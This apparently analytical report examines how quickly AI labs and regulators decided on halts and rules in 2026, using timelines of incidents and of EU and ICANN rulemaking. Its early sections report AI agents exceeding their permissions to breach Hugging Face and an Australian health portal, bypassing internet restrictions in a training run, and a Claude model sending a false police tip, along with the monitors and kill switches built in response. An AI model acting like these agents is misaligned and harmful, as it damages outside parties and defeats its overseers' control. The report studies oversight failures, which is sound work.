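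OpenAI's board probably had time for a proper inquiry before dismissing Altman. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so safety was part of the dispute. Still, neither account describes a danger that would have become irreversible before an inquiry could finish.

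The reversal doesn't prove that the staff were right. Many of them held a financial stake in the company, and Microsoft's offer made their threat easy to carry out. Nobody asked the public, who could be harmed by the decisions of whichever leadership won. The staff in effect had a veto, but they used it only after the board had acted, when it was most disruptive.

The case is weaker evidence about halting a model. A few engineers can switch off a training run, and it stays off even if hundreds of their colleagues protest or resign.

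### Missed warnings before the July incident

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly exceeded their permissions and acted on outside computer systems. The most serious incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity by the agents around late May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

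On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had discovered the activity on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and moved to shut it down, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

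The shutdown came 23 days after the alert. The on-call staff had already settled the question wrongly, and nobody deliberated during that time. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, this counts as a failure at the task itself rather than a lack of time.

More consultation might well have helped here. If the on-call staff had spent a full day consulting the team that saw similar activity in May, they could still have stopped the evaluation 22 days sooner. It isn't clear whether they knew about the earlier observation. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, though it was judging with hindsight.

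### The two-week pause and the 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the discovery by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

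Kahn dates the two-week pause to late July. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, although the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Outsiders therefore had no chance to comment on the pause before it ended.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For its review of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis didn't cover the on-call decision of 27 June. OpenAI described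 no wider consultation of its own staff.

OpenAI had settled part of the decision in advance by committing, in its framework, to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's leaders wrote the framework and can rewrite it. On 7 August OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

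Deliberation was probably a tiny part of the expense. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing costs of the work it covers. The 14-day debate among twenty people in the earlier example used $120,000 of their time, which is 3% of the lower estimate for the investigation.

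OpenAI also changed what happens by default while staff decide whether to stop an activity. On 27 June the evaluation continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Toyota's assembly line similarly stops if nobody deals with a problem in time.

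The rule also limits how many people can take part. Three teams can look at logs together for half an hour, but a staff assembly could hardly gather in that time. Wider participation would have to come earlier, in deciding which alerts count as critical, or later, in deciding when to restart.

### The halt of 20 September

On 20 September, another agent reached an outside service during a training run. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Staff stopped the run manually roughly two and a half hours after the review began.

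Here the decision took far longer than the detection. Detection took 15 minutes, waiting for a reviewer took three, and getting from the review to the halt took 150, about 168 minutes in total. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped within about 48 minutes, so the halt came about two hours late.

OpenAI said the run had failed to stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The two and a half hours were therefore not necessarily spent in debate. Each person may have assumed that a machine or a colleague had the authority to settle the matter. Involving fewer people wouldn't necessarily fix this, but naming in advance the one who must decide probably would.

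OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to their use with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the gap in its controls was closed and had tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that training then resumed without internet access.

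An 11-day pause leaves time for deliberation that a 30-minute alert does not. The staff committee in the hospital example took five days to decide, so a similar committee could have debated the conditions for restarting while engineers worked on the fault, without lengthening the pause. OpenAI instead set its own conditions and judged for itself when it had met them. In Sweden, an outside inspector rules on a contested work stoppage.

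During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement adds to the decision costs of every run, including harmless ones, but the lab incurs most of them before training starts or during a planned break, when delay is much less dangerous.

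### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each job receives an identification number when a researcher starts it, as Raj explained in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. A stop order cancels the permission, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request.

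OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would barely have affected the September incident, in which 150 minutes passed between review and halt. A monitoring system's ability to send the stop order itself could save more time. The halt need not wait for staff who are unsure whether they should act, and they can debate the alert afterwards.

Someone still has to decide in advance what triggers an automatic halt. If they set the threshold too high, the 35-second limit never applies. A threshold that is too low interrupts a lot of legitimate research, and researchers who lose work to false alarms may press for a looser rule.

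### How long problems went unnoticed

Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, and on Monday it notified the affected organisations.

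Within hours of finding the first evidence, Anthropic decided to stop, but 12 to 16 weeks had passed since the earliest incident. The company checked 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents within two days of starting. It had not looked closely enough before. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

In another case that went unnoticed for more than two months, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July during an automated test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Police said Anthropic ended the testing process responsible when it found the tip, according to Hindustan Times'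 *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

Anthropic took 81 days to detect and report a false tip submitted by its Claude AI, a delay the police called unacceptable. Detection took 72 of those days (89%), and another nine passed before Anthropic called the police. Internal discussion may have taken some of those nine days, but the company was also dealing with other cases. It briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, as Anderson reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay did little damage because the website had already marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

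OpenAI took longer to notify the victim in an Australian case. One of its agents gained unauthorised access to a government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax.

| Incident | Time before anyone at the lab noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Unknown, but staff saw signs in late May | Shutdown about eight weeks later, 23 days after the June alert |
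| Australian portal (OpenAI) | 54 days | 30 more days before OpenAI told the government |
| Security tests (Anthropic) | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Tests stopped the same day, victims notified four days later |
| False tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | Nine more days before Anthropic told the police |
| September training run (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | About two and a half hours before staff stopped the run |

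In three of these cases, most of the delay came from slow detection. The main problem in the Hugging Face case was a mistaken judgement, and in September it was confusion over who should act. None of the long delays came from consulting too many people. Slow deliberation is most likely to have occurred in the month before OpenAI notified Australia, but the published dates don't show how that month was spent.

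Detecting the false tip in half the time would have saved 36 days, four times as many as telling the police as soon as Anthropic knew. Detection time depends partly on earlier decisions. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Staff who doubted that choice could have challenged it in an ordinary meeting months before anything went wrong. A lab that excludes staff from such meetings to save time may lose far more time later.

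The table includes only incidents that the labs found and chose to report, and the labs supplied most of the dates. Any incidents still undiscovered have longer detection times than the table shows.

People outside the labs got involved mainly after the harm. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, about a month after the company's disclosure. California sued in November, citing 80 incidents and accusing OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits can make a company more careful in future, but they come much too late to stop a training run.

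### Letters, a union vote and a resignation

Staff had no formal vote on any of these halts, but in 2026 they campaigned for a slower pace. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, received more than 1,000 signatures. It had much less immediate effect than the letter OpenAI's staff signed in 2023.

The earlier letter came from over 90% of one company's employees and made two demands that the directors could meet that night. The July signatories worked for competing companies, asked the US government to support tools that did not yet exist, and did not threaten to leave together. A petition can collect signatures quickly even when no decision-maker has to answer it.

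Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK took a more formal route by holding a union vote. Unlike a chat group, a ballot can settle whether employees want a union to represent them, but it doesn't settle whether the company will release a model. A British employer has ten working days to answer a union's first formal request for recognition. If the employer refuses, the union can apply for compulsory recognition, but the bargaining rights it wins cover only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include more.

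DeepMind's staff could use a union to negotiate a role in safety decisions, and the company would find a union harder to ignore than a few worried individuals. Unless they won that role in bargaining, a recognised union could have real power over working conditions but very little over a dangerous model. The German works councils have a similar limit, since their consent rights don't extend to product releases.

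The reaction was quicker when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on Tuesday 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A New York Times report in The Irish Times, which drew on a dozen employees at several companies, describes what followed. Staff discussed the resignation in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development. On Thursday a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. That week Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

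Coxon could resign without a quorum or a notice period, so the resignation had almost no decision costs for anyone else. It also ended whatever influence Coxon had inside Anthropic. If the most worried researchers all leave, their less worried colleagues will judge the next alert. Mishkin acknowledged this trade-off by encouraging those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

### Nine hours to endorse a slower pace

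On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four competing labs publicly supported slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the times of their statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival lab, agreed an hour later. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m.

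The leaders could move this fast because they did not have to agree on much, and each could post a message without a board vote, a staff ballot or a common text. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed to be worked out. Berkowitz pointed out that the labs had yet to agree on what "slow" meant or what outside oversight would involve. The labs' interests are most likely to differ on those questions, so most of the decision costs were still to come.

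How much the staff contributed to this is unclear. Coxon had resigned only four days earlier, and executives were hearing similar worries from their employees. But the labs also faced a hostile public and members of Congress who wanted to act before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed everyone involved, and staff pressure may have affected the timing more than the substance.

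Binding commitments came more slowly. In September President Trump hosted Amodei and other technology leaders, and they signed an agreement to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH. On 16 November, 65 days after the endorsements, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI linked this work to its commitments under a White House accord, ITPro reported.

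At the end of November, OpenAI was still proposing shared standards that would require labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability levels, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Four lab leaders endorse a slower pace | Nobody |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins to halt training after an incident | OpenAI, by its own decision |
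| September | Technology leaders sign an agreement with Trump | The signatories, though only "morally" |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces outside assessors | OpenAI, through agreements with four organisations |
| End of November | OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds | Nobody |

The outside assessments are the clearest new constraint, but they bind only one company. The assessors can inspect internal models, training data and monitoring systems, and they will publish some of what they find. This gives them voice and better information than most outsiders have, but it doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a training run, which Schwartz would call "say".

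The September halt was the only step in the table that stopped any training, and it resulted from an incident, not from the endorsements eight days earlier. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt it competitively and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position has an incentive to keep its halts short, even if its staff want more time to deliberate.

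An agreement among the labs would reduce that incentive but could create a legal problem. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to take a break. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown might look like such an agreement even if safety were the motive. This fear could also slow decisions, because lawyers would have to vet discussions that engineers might otherwise finish in an afternoon. The Times report doesn't identify any authority that had threatened a case, so the risk may be smaller than the companies believe.

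A lab can avoid the antitrust question by halting alone, as OpenAI did. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Halting alone would be quicker to arrange, but the lab that stopped would take all the losses while its competitors kept working. Amodei acknowledged in an essay that joint action by democracies has a similar limit, because they can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones.

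If a government imposed the same requirement on every lab, the labs would no longer need to negotiate an agreement among themselves. They would still compete over the rule's content, and the decision would take as long as the government's procedures.

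## European AI rules: the code of practice and the delayed standards

In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups share the work of making rules. The European Union's AI Act provides two recent examples of how long this takes. About 1,000 people took part in the first, a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which its drafters finished in a little over nine months. A much smaller committee has been working since 2023 on technical standards for high-risk AI, requested by the European Commission, the EU's executive. By the end of November 2026, it had completed only one of the main standards.

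The code is for companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that make models with many possible uses. The standards are for AI systems in sensitive roles, such as screening job applicants, assisting the police or running critical infrastructure.

### Nine months to write a code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and called for a finished code of practice by 2 May 2025. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) warned that this nine-month timeline required a streamlined process.

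The Commission's AI Office kept the drafting process short mainly by limiting who could decide. It appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs wrote every draft. Participants could comment on the drafts but did not vote, so in Schwartz's terms they had voice without say.

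| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting of all participants | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 35 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 82 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 121 |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. If each took a working day to write, the total was about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one person's work. But people wrote them at the same time, and the chairs published the next draft within five weeks. They could hardly have published it so soon if they had needed all the contributors to agree.

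The final code came out 69 days late. That delay is close to the 60 days that passed between the Act's entry into force and the first meeting. The process took another 283 days after that meeting, only nine more than the Act had allowed in total.

The last step was the slowest. Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final text followed 102 days later. The dates don't show how much of that time was used for writing and how much for talks with companies and governments. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies then had about three weeks before their legal duties began on 2 August.

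Companies also had more influence than the other participants. The European Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that declines can show in other ways that it complies with the law. The chairs therefore had reason to avoid a text that the largest companies would reject, even though no company had a formal veto. Similarly, managers at Mondragon revise a plan before the assembly votes because they expect objections.

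### Incident reports within days

The code's safety and security chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, counted from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's files | 5 days |
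| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The nine-month process produced a rule that works in two days. People argued over the rule before any emergency, as with the German works councils' deadlines.

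In one of the 2026 cases, a five-day limit would have cut up to 25 of the 30 days that OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the breach of its health portal, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the breach was discovered.

A report doesn't stop a model either. In the hospital example, staff recognise the problem on day 3 and somebody must decide by day 10. A report under the five-day limit could arrive as late as day 8, which would leave officials two days. They might have even less time, because the duty to report applies to serious incidents, not early signs of them.

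The code also had little enforcement behind it at first. The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026), a year after the duties began and almost two years after the first meeting. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

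### How a harmonised standard is made

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that a company may ignore the standard and interpret the law for itself, but it then loses that presumption.

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025.

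The national bodies appoint experts to the committee's working groups, which try to reach consensus on a draft. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and experts who disagree can ask the group to reconsider it. The Commission reviews the draft before a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. A draft passes only if enough national bodies support it and their countries have enough of the population. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. The Commission checks the standard a final time before citing it.

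The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one to have completed all these steps. It specifies how a company should organise and document its work on high-risk AI. The working group unanimously agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. The national bodies then rejected the draft. Too few countries supported it, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft attracted 1,288 comments, according to the newsletter (2026).

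The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to settle the remaining disputes. If the experts had discussed every comment there, they would have had less than two minutes for each. Instead, the editor proposed answers to all the comments in advance, and the experts were to examine only the requests for reconsideration at the meeting.

The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. That was exactly a year after the working group agreed.

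| Stage of EN 18286 | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to agreement in the working group | 876 | 71% |
| To the end of the public enquiry | 100 | 8% |
| To the end of the formal vote | 140 | 11% |
| To citation in the Official Journal | 125 | 10% |

The whole process took 1,241 days, more than four times as long as the code of practice took. Drafting took up most of that time, though the votes and the public enquiry are more visible signs of participation.

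### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September their technical boards paused new AI projects that the Commission hadn't requested. Two weeks later they agreed that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available.

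Several of the people leading the work asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process because handpicked experts would now complete the drafts, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The working groups would still comment on each draft before the enquiry, but commenting on a nearly finished text gives an expert less power than helping to write it. The change therefore moved the standards some way towards the method used for the code. The committee's chair responded with a plan that took the objections into account in carrying out the measures.

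The option to skip the formal vote saved no time for EN 18286, because the draft failed its enquiry and so needed the vote. The option may also have made failure more likely. If a draft passed its enquiry and skipped the vote, the committee would address the comments only in the next version of the standard. A country that wanted changes before publication therefore had a reason to vote no, whereas before it might have voted yes with comments. This is a guess, because ETUC's newsletter doesn't give the countries' reasons.

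### The standards in late 2026

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July, lists 35 projects still under development in the committee. EN 18286 was the only finished standard on its list that supports the Act's high-risk requirements.

The risk management standard is probably the most important of the unfinished ones, since it covers how companies should identify and control the dangers of a system. Finland invited comments on the draft from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026), and Germany did so from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, 2026).

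The drafts on cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does) entered the enquiry stage in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft was due to reach that stage in August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, so it was more than eight months late. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, according to the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Latest known status |
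|---|---|
| Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | German comment period closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | In enquiry from May 2026, publication projected for January 2027 |
| Logging | In enquiry from May 2026, publication projected for May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Working group's final draft due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
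| Datasets and bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (checking that a system complies) | Under development in July 2026 |

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. By late 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready. The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act.

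Under the original proposal, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. The final law uses only the fixed dates. Duties for systems in sensitive roles now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

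Fixed dates give companies less reason to stall. Under the original proposal, a company that wanted to avoid the duties could have gained up to sixteen months if the standards committee worked slowly. Now the duties begin whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can still hope for another postponement, and the first one makes that hope more reasonable.

The Omnibus became applicable on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have started. Lawmakers took about eight months to agree on a delay. If they had taken nine, companies would have faced the duties with no harmonised standard in legal effect.

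While the committee works, high-risk systems can stay on the market without meeting these requirements. The default therefore favours companies selling the systems over people who might be harmed. Suppose a hiring program unfairly rejects ten qualified applicants a day, and complying with the Act would have prevented this. Over the sixteen-month delay, it would unfairly reject 4,870 people. The harm could continue after December 2027, because systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

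The EU could have applied the law without waiting for the standards. Companies could have interpreted the requirements themselves, though small firms especially might have struggled to do so. The Act also lets the European Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps instead.

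The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 was cited 76 days after CEN and CENELEC's publication notice of 30 July. If the logging standard is published at the end of May 2027 and takes as long to be cited, it will have legal effect in mid-August. Companies would then have less than four months to build it into their systems, and a failed vote could use up that time.

### Why the standards were late

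The committee started work before the Act was final, because the Commission's first request concerned a proposal for the Act, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, nearly 14 months after that request, which left about nine months until the first deadline. This largely explains why the committee missed it. The Commission then extended the deadline to August 2026, but by that date the committee had published only one of the main standards.

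National voting can't have caused the first missed deadline either. The working group agreed on its quality management draft 167 days after the finished standard was due, and no country had voted on it yet. Without the enquiry and the formal vote, the standard would have had legal effect up to 240 days sooner, but still long after the April 2025 deadline.

Consensus inside the working groups is a more plausible cause of the delay. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, the standards bodies acknowledged that building consensus takes time. The code is a rough comparison, because its chairs faced many of the same disagreements and could settle them by choosing a wording. But the code states what companies commit to do and leaves much of the detail to them, while a harmonised standard should include tests that give the same result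 when other people repeat them. Chairs with full control of the standard's text would still have had to work out those tests.

Technical difficulty would also help to explain why some standards are further along than others. The consensus rules can't explain this difference because they apply to every standard. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, and work on that subject finished first. The drafts on bias and datasets were still in the working groups in early 2026. Measuring whether a dataset represents the people it will affect is a harder problem, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a bank. Even quality management required new work, because the Commission had rejected an existing international standard whose concept of risk differed from the Act's.

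The pattern isn't perfect. Cybersecurity is highly technical, but its draft entered the enquiry stage in the same month as the one on risk management. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Making the standards fit together is as much a problem of coordination as of technical knowledge, since several groups were writing texts that had to be consistent.

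Experienced people were also scarce. The standards bodies told officials that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. In early 2025, 195 people were eligible for a survey of the committee's participants, which is fewer than six for each of the 35 projects on Luxembourg's list. This is a rough average, because many experts work on several projects and the two figures are from different years. The pause on new projects suggests that the technical boards also saw a shortage of time. Adding newcomers might have made the committee more representative, but they would have needed training before they could reduce anyone's workload.

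The evidence on industry influence is the weakest. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of 143 committee members, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The Commission cited a different survey, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That survey was voluntary, and the two counts may have classified consultants differently.

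Neither figure shows who slowed the work down. Companies that sell high-risk systems may benefit from a postponement, but many also want a standard quickly because it makes compliance more certain. Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small firms, leads the group that drafted the first finished standard. To test whether large companies caused delays, a researcher would need to know who raised each objection and how long the group spent on it.

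The committee's minutes are not public. The Commission said that it did not receive them directly and held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing minutes might make experts more cautious and slow meetings further, but it would also make deliberate stalling easier to detect.

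On the available evidence, the late start and the difficulty of the subject probably account for most of the standards' delay up to 2025. Consensus drafting by busy and often inexperienced people lengthened the delay. The number of participants is a poor explanation, because the code of practice involved about five times as many people as the standards and took less than a quarter of the time.

### ICANN's one-year emergency rule

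An organisation that can't finish its deliberations in time can adopt a temporary rule and continue deliberating. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, did this in 2018. Its contracts required the companies that register domains such as .com to publish each owner's name, address and telephone number. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was about to make publishing those details legally risky.

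ICANN normally changes such requirements through a consensus process that includes domain companies, other businesses and civil society groups, with advice from governments. It had known the GDPR's start date for two years but had not agreed on a new policy. On 17 May 2018, its board adopted the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data, which let companies hide most of the personal information. The rule took effect on 25 May, the same day as the GDPR.

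The board could impose an emergency rule without consensus, but only for 90 days at a time and no more than a year in total. This limit put pressure on the negotiators. ICANN's policy council adopted their report on 4 March 2019, and on 15 May the board approved 27 of its 29 recommendations, according to ICANN's *Registration Data Policy for gTLDs* (2024). The emergency rule expired five days later.

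One of the approved recommendations was to keep the temporary emergency requirements in place until the permanent policy was ready. ICANN's *Interim Registration Data Policy for gTLDs* put this into effect, and companies could keep following the temporary requirements until August 2025.

| Date | Step | Time since the emergency rule began |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | Emergency rule takes effect | |
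| 15 May 2019 | Board approves most of the recommendations | Almost 1 year |
| 20 May 2019 | Emergency rule expires, interim policy continues its requirements | Almost 1 year |
| 21 August 2024 | One-year transition to the permanent policy begins | 6 years and 3 months |
| 21 August 2025 | Companies must follow the permanent policy | 7 years and 3 months |

The agreement in principle took less than a year, and turning it into a working policy took six more years. Disputes that the recommendations had not fully settled took up part of that time. ICANN's *RegDataPolicy Implementation Resource Documents* lists a year-long exchange about Recommendation 12. The council sent a clarification in March 2021, the board replied in October, the council answered in January 2022 and the board confirmed the result in March.

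Another recommendation concerned urgent requests for hidden data, for example when the police need to identify a domain's owner because somebody's life is in danger. The board approved it in May 2019, but the rule entered the policy only on 12 May 2026. Companies must now acknowledge an urgent request within two hours and normally answer it within 24 hours (ICANN, 2026). Like the code of practice, this rule requires quick action and came from a slow process, but here people with urgent requests had to wait seven years for it.

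### When a temporary rule becomes permanent

ICANN's board adopted the emergency rule eight days before the GDPR took effect. This solved the immediate problem, because domain companies had a common rule from the first day. Without one, each company would have had to choose between breaking its contract and risking a fine.

It also made further delay easier to tolerate, because domain companies could comply with the interim policy indefinitely while the police and others who wanted the hidden data had to wait for the details. This does not prove that anyone stalled. The remaining questions were difficult, and some participants may have preferred the temporary arrangement to any likely replacement. But a time limit puts little pressure on negotiators if they can renew the same requirements under another name.

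The code of practice could last in a similar way. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a stopgap until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. The Commission's revised 2025 request to the committee covers only high-risk systems, so it does not include a replacement for the code. This may do little harm if the code works well, but if one of its deadlines turns out to be too long, the companies that prefer the long deadline will have no reason to hurry the replacement.

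The Omnibus delays the duties on high-risk AI systems, so companies can keep selling these systems before the safeguards apply. This is a riskier interim arrangement than ICANN's rule, which kept personal data hidden while people argued about the details.

An emergency rule for frontier AI would have to specify what happens when it expires. Suppose a regulator orders labs to keep a type of model offline for 90 days while everyone negotiates permanent conditions. If the order lapses, a lab can gain by prolonging the talks until day 91. If it continues until there is an agreement, opponents of the model can gain by never agreeing. The regulator could remove both incentives by naming an independent panel in advance and requiring it to choose the permanent conditions on day 90 if the negotiators have not agreed on them.

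## Public input and shared control at AI companies

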